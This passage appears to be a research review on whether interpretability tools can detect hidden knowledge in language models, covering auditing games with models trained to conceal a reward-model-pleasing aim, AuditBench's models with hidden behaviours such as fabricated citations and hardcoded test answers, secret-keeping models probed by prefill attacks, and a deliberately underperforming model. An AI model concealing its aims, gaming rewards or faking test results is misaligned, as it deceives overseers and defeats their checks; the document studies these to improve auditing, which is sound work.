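The model also continued text with lines of a fixed width, which requires keeping track of how many characters are in a line. It broke its lines in roughly the right place, but no character counts appeared in the lens. When it was asked for the length of a line instead, number words did appear. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties then changed one answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

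In the Kyle case, only an intervention during the blackmail decision itself would therefore bear directly on the use claim.

In a broader intervention, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions barely declined. On grade-school math problems, the model did much better when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because it could reread intermediate results in its own text instead of holding them in its activations.

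### Reading the steps of a math problem

Arithmetic provides longer chains of hidden steps. Opus 4.5 correctly completed "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, and 21, 42, and 49 reached the top of the J-lens's list at successively later layers. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed with interventions that these were the layers at which each step mattered.

*Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (June 2026) gave NLAs a harder test. It applied public NLAs to Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion) as they attempted about 900 competition problems, two-thirds from American middle-school contests and the rest from Hungarian high schools. The models had to answer without writing any working. The prompt stated each problem five times and included ten solved examples, which helped the models slightly. The NLA then described the activation at the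 last token before the answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the descriptions.

Gemma solved only 15% of the problems and Llama 18%, so many of their answers may have been guesses. On the 123 easiest problems, where hidden reasoning was more likely, each model got 45 right and 78 wrong. These are the shares of descriptions that met each standard:

| Description | Gemma, right | Gemma, wrong | Llama, right | Llama, wrong |
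|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singles out that answer | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| Hints at steps that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Resembles a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The researchers concluded that open NLAs can "possibly, but definitely not reliably" reveal such reasoning. In one of the best cases, Gemma had to find the slope of a line through two points. The NLA's description included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2, along with several irrelevant numbers. Qwen's NLA did much worse than the other two.

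Here too, the verbalizer might produce a good description from its own knowledge, by recovering the problem and the likely answer and then filling in a solution. This would explain why the descriptions were more convincing when the model was right, since it is easier to make up a path to a correct answer than to a strange one. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation descriptions from the problem statements alone. A single imitation usually reconstructed the activation less accurately than the real description, but the best of ten was equally accurate.

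A related test used an activation oracle on another model, Qwen3-8B. When the oracle received activations from the text of a problem, it produced convincing solutions that reached the right answer. It did this just as often when Qwen3-8B had got the problem badly wrong, so the oracle was probably solving the problem itself.

The NLAs were also too imprecise for this task. The researchers varied the price in a problem about how many cans of soup a dollar buys. For all three models, the average activation over all the versions was closer to the true activation than the NLA's reconstruction was. The reconstruction errors were therefore larger than the differences made by changing the price. Gemma's NLA still picked up some of these differences, while Qwen's apparently picked up none.

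The low scores are only partly evidence against the tool, because the answer key is less reliable here than for Dallas. Competition problems can often be solved in more than one way, and a model may skip the steps altogether. Gemma's NLA gave the formula for the number of diagonals in a polygon before the model answered that an octagon has 20, but Gemma might have memorized that fact. The model also may not have computed its answer by the layer the NLA reads, about two-thirds of the way through. In a tentative check, linear probes at that layer predicted the first token of Gemma's answer no better than always guessing "1".

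### Editing what an NLA writes

An NLA's second model, which turns descriptions back into activations, provides another way to test them. Researchers can edit a description, reconstruct activations from the original and edited versions, and steer the target with the difference. If z is the original description, z′ the edited one and R the reconstructor, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues computed

Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

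h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength. At 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation itself.

The researchers tried this with a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 usually ends the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the token at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description, and steered the model at that token only.

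At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines made little sense, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same replacement reliably produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, where the NLA read the layer where earlier work had found the planning.

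The result shows that the words in a description can correspond to directions that affect the output. It is weaker evidence that Opus 4.6 had planned the rhyme, because the researchers inserted "mouse" and then looked for it in the output. The vector might make "mouse" more likely in any text, even if the model had no plan.

A couplet in the J-lens experiments avoids this problem. Sonnet 4.5 planned to end a line with "fight" and wrote "the coming fight". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "fight" for "light" in the lens, the model wrote "the morning light". The swap did not involve "coming" or "morning", so the model had changed the earlier word to suit the new ending.

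Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed their other experiment so that the edit did not contain the answer. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without this line, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions did mention the reward, and the researchers edited them to say that even numbers were penalized.

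They made five descriptions of the activation at the end of the line of code, edited each one, and averaged the five resulting vectors, repeating this process ten times. Steering with these averaged vectors only at that token produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did, and the model still always answered with a number.

This is stronger evidence than the rhyme because the edit changed "reward" to "penalty" without inserting "odd" or any odd number. To produce the result, the model had to use the changed information about the reward when it chose a number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the NLA had found a belief that influenced the choice.

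However, the user asked for an odd number, and the model gives one when there is no reward. A vector that only weakened the model's information about the reward would therefore have the same effect as one that made it expect a penalty. The result suggests that the model used the reward information, but does not quite show that the edited description gave it the opposite belief. Asking for any number, odd or even, would help distinguish the two explanations. If the model expected a penalty for even numbers, it should choose odd ones more often than it does with no reward.

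Small changes to the prompt, and even to numerical details of the computation, also affected whether the model answered with an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that this behavior "appears non-replicable on the public API", the interface customers use, so outsiders apparently cannot reproduce what the steering was supposed to explain.

### When any push will do

The comparison with a random vector matters because large changes can alter an answer for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Singh and colleagues found that most open models produced unintelligible text when the tokens they were generating were steered. Milder disturbances are harder to notice because the output remains fluent and may even improve.

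In one math experiment, Gemma had to find the smallest positive whole number n such that 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The NLA's description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a type of composite number, the smallest of which is 561. When the researchers edited the description to refer to powers of two with composite neighbors and steered with the difference, Gemma answered 6.

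This is weaker evidence than it seems that the NLA had found the cause of the mistake. The researchers tried the same kind of edit on 65 wrong answers that seemed correctable, and fixed 11. When they used a vector made for a different, randomly chosen problem, they fixed 10. The vectors were not generally similar to one another, so they probably did not share a direction for correcting mistakes. Pushing Gemma away from its first answer may often be enough.

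A vector made from an unrelated description is a more demanding control than the usual random direction. An activation has thousands of dimensions, so a random direction may have little to do with anything the model uses. The unrelated vector is much more like the one being tested and differs mainly in what it is about. The odd-number experiment would be more convincing if it had included this control.

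Explaining the 561 did not require the NLA either. Opus 4.7 easily guessed the mistake from the problem and the wrong answer, so even if the NLA's description was correct, it added little to what an observer could have worked out from the text.

### States that researchers insert

Researchers can also put a concept into the model themselves, so they know that it is there and that the text does not mention it. In the concept-injection experiments of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey added a direction for a concept to Claude's activations on some trials. The prompt told Claude that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind on some trials, and asked what it detected.

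The models sometimes detected the injection and named the concept. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that the best untrained models were accurate only about 20% of the time. However, Singh and colleagues note that Claude very rarely reported an injection when there was none. The low rate of false reports matters because a model that reported injections at random on 20% of trials would have the same detection rate.

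The injected concept does not appear in the text, so a model that reliably names it must get it from its activations. Singh and colleagues therefore accept that the experiment meets their condition of privileged access, but they question what the model is detecting. In Lindsey's design, only the trials with an injection are unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting that something is odd without representing anything about its own activations.

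To separate these possibilities, they added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations alone. When the only possible answers were "injection" and "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's result, but both also often reported an injection on the new trials. When the researchers added a third option, that the text had been manipulated, Llama performed near chance and favored "injection", while Qwen mostly answered "nothing".

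Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey studied. They also acknowledge that a model could represent its own states without knowing where those states came from, so a model that confuses the two kinds of trial might still be able to introspect. The results do show that detecting an injection is not enough to prove introspection.

Detecting an injection and naming it may also be separate abilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could notice an injection even when they could not reliably identify the concept. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Gurnee and colleagues saw a similar tendency when they began Sonnet 4.5's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought. With no injection, the model was most likely to name "elephant". When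 they added a word's J-lens direction to the user's message, the model named that word in most trials. This mainly tests naming, since the reply already claimed a detection.

Training can greatly improve a model's detection of injected concepts. The model in *Training Introspective Behavior* reached 85% accuracy with no false positives, even though the injection affected only one token. Singh and colleagues caution that such training may teach a model a task-specific method rather than reveal a general ability. An injected concept is probably also easier to find than a suspicion that arises naturally, because researchers choose a direction they already know and can make it as strong as they like.

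## Models trained to hide a known secret

Researchers can train a secret into a model's weights instead of adding a concept to its activations. They train the model to have a trait, such as an aim or a belief about the user, and not to admit it. Investigators who don't know the trait then try to identify it, some with an interpretability tool and some without. The tool's uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates. Researchers call the trained model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people, and they call the investigation an auditing game.

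Training a model to hide a known secret avoids some of the problems with probes and interventions. Researchers who label replies as deceptive have to guess what the model intended, but here they chose the trait themselves. The secret also does not have to appear in the prompt, whereas anyone can work out Texas from a question about Dallas. The test can therefore provide evidence about the added-information claim as well as the presence claim. However, researchers have to assume that a trait planted on purpose resembles one that a model picks up in ordinary training.

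### Four teams and a hidden aim

Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind in 2025. Their target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim to do whatever gets high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's replies during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how it acquired this aim. Its training text included invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate and scoring replies lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. These 47 habits are symptoms of the hidden aim.

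Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. This result does not measure how much the tools helped, because a team can investigate the model only once and nobody knows how the same people would have done without the tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that success depended crucially on access to the training data. The invented documents in that data explain the biases in plain English, so anyone who can search them can find the answer without learning anything from the activations.

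Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with language-model agents, which researchers can restart from scratch as often as they like. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the successful SAE worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating data. If so, it would not help find an aim that no document describes.

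### Secrets that a model denies knowing

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) compares white-box methods, which read activations, with black-box methods on three kinds of secret. One model gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never says it, as in the party game Taboo. Another receives an instruction in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. It follows the instruction, for example by replying in three sentences, but will not reveal it. A third answers questions as if the user were female, or male in another version, but denies knowing the user's gender. Its training data never state the gender, so the model has to infer it from the answers it learns to give.

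Cywiński and colleagues checked that the models had learned their secrets by giving them tasks that depend on the secret, such as questions where the right answer differs for men and women. The trained models scored about as well as the original models did with the secret written in the prompt. Without the secret in the prompt, the original models scored at or near chance.

The auditor was a smaller language model that knew what kind of secret to look for. It read one prompt and reply and, in some conditions, a tool's output, then guessed the secret. Cywiński and colleagues wanted the auditor to be weaker than the target because people may soon have to audit models more capable than any they can trust. But a weak auditor also makes it easier for a tool to help. They acknowledge that a person or a capable model might uncover these secrets just by talking to the target for longer.

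On ordinary prompts, words from the logit lens and features from an SAE improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same outputs from the original model did not help, except slightly on the coded instructions, which that model can already partly decode. This comparison is good evidence for the presence claim because it shows that the useful information came from training on the secret, not from the prompt or the tool.

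Black-box methods did better when researchers asked for the secret directly. In a prefill attack, researchers write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message, and its training to keep the secret may not carry over to that role. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instructions and the user's gender. White-box tools also did better than reading the transcript alone, but by a smaller margin.

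Almost no technique recovered the secret words when the prompt demanded them. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, and prefill attacks did notably better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language. White-box tools had a different problem. The word was in the activations during only some of the refusals, because a model can refuse to reveal a word without representing it. The same problem may have affected Li and colleagues' tests with invented people.

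In a post introducing activation oracles, Anthropic reports that they matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four tasks. Three of the four tasks were to uncover the secrets from Cywiński and colleagues, and the other was to work out how fine-tuning had made a model misaligned. The oracles did worse than the best earlier method only on the coded instructions, where black-box prompting can get the model to reveal its secret. They were trained only on activations from the original models, so they could not have learned the secrets during training.

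The gender task also addresses the worry that an oracle might draw a conclusion itself and attribute it to the model. When the model refuses to state the user's gender and the prompt contains no clue to it, the oracle cannot infer the gender from the text. If it still names the right gender more often than chance, the information must come from the changes training made to the model.

However, the researchers gave the oracle a hint by asking it "What is the secret word?", which nobody would think to ask about an unfamiliar model.

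### Fifty-six models with unknown faults

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to test investigators who have no such hint. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as making up citations about AI safety, subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They made 56 models, four for each behavior, by combining two ways of installing the behavior with two ways of training the model not to confess it.

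To install a behavior, the researchers trained each model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers used automated attacks to collect confessions and had another model rewrite them to reveal nothing. The milder training taught the models to imitate the rewritten replies. The harsher training used a method called KTO, which also penalized the original confessions.

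The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten predictions, and a run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behavior. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone.

The best tools were black-box methods with a helper, a second language model that writes many varied prompts for the target and returns all the replies. With the helper, the success rate was 58.0% for having the target continue raw text, 53.2% for having it write the user's messages, and 51.6% for prefilling its replies. Without the helper, the same methods scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat.

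White-box tools helped with some models and got in the way with others. These are the average effects of the five that Sheshadri and colleagues tested:

| How the target was trained | Change in success compared with chat alone |
|---|---|
| Invented documents, milder training against confessing | up 6.7 percentage points |
| Demonstrations, milder training against confessing | almost none |
| Invented documents, harsher training against confessing | down 3.5 points |
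| Demonstrations, harsher training against confessing | down 3.8 points |

These averages include one tool that was harmful overall, which was steering the target toward honesty. This often made the target claim faults it did not have. The agent wasted time on these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. Activation oracles and one other type of steering were the strongest of the five tools, and each beat chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviors.

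A tool can help without being necessary. One model was trained on documents to be skeptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE, because the SAE's features on AI governance led it to ask about specific policies. But it discovered the skepticism in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with prefilling and a helper. For the models that favored Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped. Having the target write the user's messages revealed the bias in at least 14 of 16 runs for both models with the milder training, because it wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

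The poor results for white-box tools are weak evidence that the activations lacked the information. The SAE, the logit lens and the oracle read activations from 50 generic prompts, and a behavior such as a bias toward Anthropic's researchers may not be active on any of them. The agent also failed to use some good evidence. For example, one model hardcoded the expected answers to coding tests that it could not pass honestly. The SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior.

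Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A more capable investigator might close it, so the success rates reflect both the tool and the agent using it. The comparison also doesn't equalize total token use across tools, because the 25,000-token limit excludes the text that the tools return.

Sheshadri and colleagues mention a game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Tools that use a model's internals might have succeeded, but the result does not show that they would have.

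### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the model with the 47 habits to test whether an NLA could reveal the model's aim to an investigator with no access to the training data. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that did not include the invented documents. The investigator was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original game. It could chat with the model and, depending on the condition, use the NLA, the SAE or a search of the training data. It had to identify the root cause of the model's misbehavior and as many of the resulting habits as it could.

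Anthropic reports that agents without training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent noticed something odd, such as chocolate in a recipe, and ran the NLA over the reply. Some of the NLA's output described the behavior as an example of known reward-model biases.

The SAE did not reliably help in any condition. It had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of a reward-model bias. The NLA mainly helped the agent connect a habit to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits the agent found.

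Agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, did well with search alone, and the NLA added nothing. They often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents did worse when they could also search the data from later stages of training. They tended to assume that the fault came from those stages and spent most of their searches there. The NLA did raise the win rate in that condition, so how much it helped depended on how well the agent searched.

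The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases, but not reward models. An investigator with an unfamiliar model would have no earlier study to show which layer to read, so these win rates may be higher than a real audit would achieve.

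### Whose knowledge did the NLA report?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the NLA already contained some information about the invented Oxford paper because it started from the audited model's weights. Given an activation about chocolate in an omelette, the verbalizer might have drawn the claim that reward models favor chocolate from its own weights rather than from the activation. Li and colleagues found this kind of error when they tested verbalizers on their invented world.

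The effect of the layer is some evidence against this explanation. If the verbalizer drew on its memory of the paper whenever it detected one of the biases, the NLAs at the later layer should have mentioned reward models too, assuming that they started from the same weights. A more direct test would be to ask an ordinary Haiku 3.5 for a recipe with chocolate and run the same NLA on its activations. That model was not trained on the invented documents, so any mention of reward-model bias would have to come from the verbalizer.

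The NLA could support the added-information claim even if the activation did not represent the hidden aim. But if the NLA works by getting a copy of the model to repeat its training text, researchers should compare it with methods that do the same with less compute. One option is the AuditBench tool that uses a helper's prompts to have the target model continue raw text. This tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on invented documents.

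The grading also changed in a way that helps the NLA. A report won if it established that the model knew its biases were a documented phenomenon. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rubric from Bricken and colleagues gave too little credit to reports that established this with evidence from the model's internals, so they added a clause to credit such evidence. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rubric until the automatic grader agreed with them, and then kept the rubric fixed for all the runs.

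Some change was reasonable, because a rubric that expects evidence from training data is unfair to an agent that has none. But under the new clause, an NLA description that calls a habit a known reward-model bias can count as evidence that the model knows this. The audit was meant partly to test whether such descriptions are reliable. An agent with only chat cannot produce this kind of evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure the clause's effect by grading only the root cause each report names, without the supporting evidence.

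### Traces of narrow training

The training data can also make a model's secret too easy to find. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word models without unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations toward their secrets, which made white-box tools unrealistically effective at finding the words. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as many unrelated examples as secret-related ones.

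Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured this bias directly. They ran a model on the openings of 10,000 ordinary web texts, once before fine-tuning and once after, and computed

δⱼ = average of (h_after,ⱼ − h_before,ⱼ)

Here h is the activation at the middle layer, and j is the token's position, from first to fifth. The texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning, so if training had changed only how the model handles relevant prompts, δ should reveal little about what the model learned.

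They interpreted δ with the logit lens and a version of Patchscopes, and also used δ to steer the fine-tuned model. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. Interpreting its δ produced words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered the model with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

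Minder and colleagues then gave this information to an agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 model organisms had learned. With δ and five chances to question the models, the agent identified at least the broad purpose of the training for 91% of them. An agent without δ did so for 39%, even with 50 chances. The agent with δ gave a correct, more detailed answer for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without it. Even without questioning the models, the agent with δ identified the broad purpose for 82%.

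The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about baking cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along δ with its value before fine-tuning. The three models they tested got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary text.

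This is a large uplift, but it concerns what a model was trained on, not what it represents in a particular conversation. A secret that affects how the model processes even the opening words of an unrelated web page is much easier to find than a suspicion that arises once. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of this kind after broad training for chat, so tools that do well on narrowly trained models may do worse on deployed ones.

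Adding one unrelated text for every ten training documents weakened the traces significantly. When the mix contained equal amounts of each, the agents' average grades were no higher than the grade for naming the topic. However, some models then learned the planted facts less well, most clearly Llama 3.2 1B.

AuditBench's results fit this account, since white-box tools were most useful on models trained only on documents about a behavior and made little difference on models whose training was half ordinary conversation. But the document-trained models also confessed more readily, so the traces may not fully explain the difference.

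### The same behavior, trained differently

To test how much the training method matters, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built 61 model organisms from two small open models using seven techniques. How easily interpretability tools could identify a behavior depended strongly on the training objective, the behavior itself, the base model and how the researchers generated the training data. Large differences remained even after they accounted for how strongly each model showed the behavior.

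They also tried a more realistic method, including examples of the behavior in a stage of the model's normal chat training instead of adding the behavior to a finished model. The resulting models were often harder to interpret than standard organisms, as were many models that learned the behavior by imitating another model.

These results suggest that standard model organisms make interpretability tools look better than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that poor training can also make the tools look worse. Narrow training sometimes damaged a model so badly that it repeated itself in ordinary chat. Across 19 organisms from the *Lottery* collection, the logit lens did better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76) and chat quality (0.61).

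They found a similar pattern in 80 models from Pando, the benchmark of hidden decision rules. They trained new versions with DPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, instead of training them to imitate correct answers. The new versions kept more of the base model's abilities. The logit lens, one of nine tools they ran, improved most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had improved most.

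The relationship was less consistent in a third set of models, which Wang and colleagues built themselves. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to let a patient's gender, age or race influence its answers to medical questions, for example by choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Among the models with the racial bias, the J-lens revealed more of the bias in those with higher medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among the models with the gender bias, it revealed less in those with better chat quality (−0.40). All these findings are correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that preserving a model's abilities makes its secret easier to find.

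They also dispute the advice from Minder and colleagues to mix in as much unrelated data as possible. In all six comparisons on the medical models, adding chat data made the written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's. Models sometimes picked up habits from the chat data, such as using bullet points. But the medical models had almost no readable traces in their activations even without the chat data, so the experiment shows a drawback of adding it but could not have shown the benefit of reducing those traces.

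Wang and colleagues prefer to train the behavior strongly and then move the weights part of the way back toward the original model:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained

Setting q = 1 gives the fully trained model, and q = 0 gives the original. For one model with an age bias, lowering q to 0.8 did not noticeably reduce how often the bias appeared, and the model's medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning improved as q fell. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that resemblance to the original model is only a proxy for realism. Someone could optimize for it without making the model organism more like a model that had developed a problem on its own.

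### The case for planted secrets

Researchers still use model organisms because planted traits are the only ones they can be certain a model has. Cywiński and colleagues call a known ground truth central to validating audits. A grader can check an NLA's report of a hidden aim against what the researchers planted, and can do the same with every other tool.

Sheshadri and colleagues accept that nobody knows which training method best imitates the faults of future models. They recommend testing tools on models trained in many ways, so that a tool cannot succeed just by exploiting the side effects of one method. Anthropic likewise calls its auditing game a toy model of misalignment and says it interprets the results cautiously.

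Researchers know what they trained a model to do, but not when its activations represent the secret, so a tool that finds no trace of the secret during a refusal may be right. The base model can also have problems that researchers didn't train into it. If an auditing agent reports one of these, the grader may count the audit as a failure even though the problem is real.

The traces that Minder and colleagues found suggest that planted secrets are often easier to find than natural ones, but the damaged models in Wang and colleagues' study may be an exception. If planted secrets were always easier to find, a tool's failure on an organism would be strong evidence against the tool. Planted secrets also differ from the suspicion in the Kyle case because an organism learns its secret over hundreds or thousands of training examples, whereas Opus 4.6 would have had to form its suspicion while reading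 a single story.

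## Predicting behaviour with and without the tool

Researchers can check a tool's findings against a secret they planted in a model, but planting it makes the model unusual. With an ordinary model, they can ask observers to predict how it would respond to a slightly different prompt, then run it on that prompt to check. If observers with an interpretability tool predict the response better than observers without it, the tool has given them information about the model.

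### Explanations as predictions

Researchers call this standard counterfactual simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defined it for language models' explanations of their own answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) illustrates it with a model that says dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals do. The user will now expect the model to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation led the user to a wrong prediction, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

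In the formal definition, a person reads an input, the model's answer and the explanation. For each new input, the person either infers what the model would answer or decides that the explanation doesn't settle it. A good explanation lets the person infer the model's answers to many new inputs, and those inferences are correct.

People can often predict a model's answer without any explanation, so the test needs a baseline. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) follows earlier work in collecting predictions both before and after people see the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the two predictions as

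ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)

ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

Here P is the predictor, x the original input, y the model's answer, x′ the changed input and e the explanation. To measure an interpretability tool's uplift, researchers use its output as e and compare P's accuracy with and without e. P must have the same text and the same number of queries to the model in both cases, because extra queries could improve a prediction even without the tool.

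### Hidden rules and three kinds of explanation

Zhong and colleagues designed Pando to meet these conditions. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, to make yes/no decisions about whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film or whether a request violates a policy. Each input has ten named fields, such as a car's price and condition. Each model learned its own randomly generated decision tree, which uses one to four of the fields.

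The training also controlled what each model said about its reasons. A third of the models learned only to make decisions. Another third learned to add a truthful reason that named the fields in their rule. The rest learned to give a misleading reason, taken from a different rule that shared no fields with the real one.

The observer received ten inputs with the model's decisions and, in most conditions, one tool's output for the same inputs. GPT-5.1 worked out a rule from this material, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 new inputs. In one condition, the observer received the model's stated reason instead of a tool's output. The researchers got this reason by writing the model's decision followed by "because" and letting the model continue.

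These are the percentages of new decisions that the observer predicted correctly:

| Information besides the ten decisions | No training in explanation | Truthful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Input gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
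| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Input gradients estimate how much a small change to each word of the input would push the model toward yes or no. Relevance patching is a refined version of the same calculation. Circuit tracing maps how features influence one another between the input and the answer.

A test can easily overstate a tool's value if it doesn't compare the tool with asking the models for their reasons. In the middle column, relevance patching beat the observer with no extra information by 6.4 points, which would look like a clear success on its own, but asking the models gave a gain of 8.8 points. The observers with tools did not also receive the stated reasons, so the experiment doesn't show whether relevance patching adds anything to a truthful explanation.

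Relevance patching improved predictions most when the model's own words were no help. In the models with misleading explanations, the stated reason made predictions slightly worse, but relevance patching still improved them by 3.7 points. The gain shrank as the observer saw more example decisions, so the tool was partly a substitute for more queries. With three examples instead of ten, the gain was about 10 points in the models that gave no explanation or a misleading one.

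### Which field is there and which field decides

Relevance patching identified the fields in a rule better than these accuracies suggest. Zhong and colleagues scored the observer's choice of fields with F1, which penalizes both wrong fields and missing ones. In the models without explanation training, relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. Much of this gain did not carry over to prediction accuracy because the observer still had to guess details such as the price at which a decision changes.

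To find out why the other tools helped so little, Zhong and colleagues converted the tools' outputs into importance scores for five fields in 80 of the car models, then analyzed what made the scores vary. If a tool always gives "brand" a high score and "color" a low one, whatever the model's rule, the variation depends on the field. If "brand" scores highly only in models that use the brand to decide, the variation depends on the rule.

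For relevance patching, the identity of the field explained about 3% of the variation, and whether the rule used that field explained a further 56%. The figures were 47% and 2% for the logit lens, and 33% and 0.2% for one way of selecting SAE features.

One model's rule was to approve used cars, and one of its inputs was a used BMW. SAE features for this input included the BMW brand, car models and vehicle safety. These descriptions fit the input, but they would fit it equally well if the rule were about price. Relevance patching gave its highest score to the car's condition.

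The analysis is somewhat unfair to SAEs because it counts a feature only if its written label mentions the field, so it misses any feature that tracks the decision under another label. Pando also suits gradients, since every rule depends on a few words in the prompt and a gradient can assign importance to those words, whereas no single word in the Kyle transcript corresponds to a suspicion of being tested. Still, the SAE and logit lens results are a warning that a tool can describe an activation correctly without helping to predict the model's decision.

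Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, try to build a better observer. In about 25 hours, it tested 78 versions and raised accuracy on the car models to 82.7%, from 80.7% with relevance patching. It tried SAE features, attention weights and other sources of information, but none helped in a new way.

### Odd behavior in ordinary prompts

Pando's models follow rules that researchers invented. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They built a system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), to find such behaviour and work out its causes.

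CHIVE runs a target model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It then tests possible causes by editing the prompt, sampling 30 new responses for each edit and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs.

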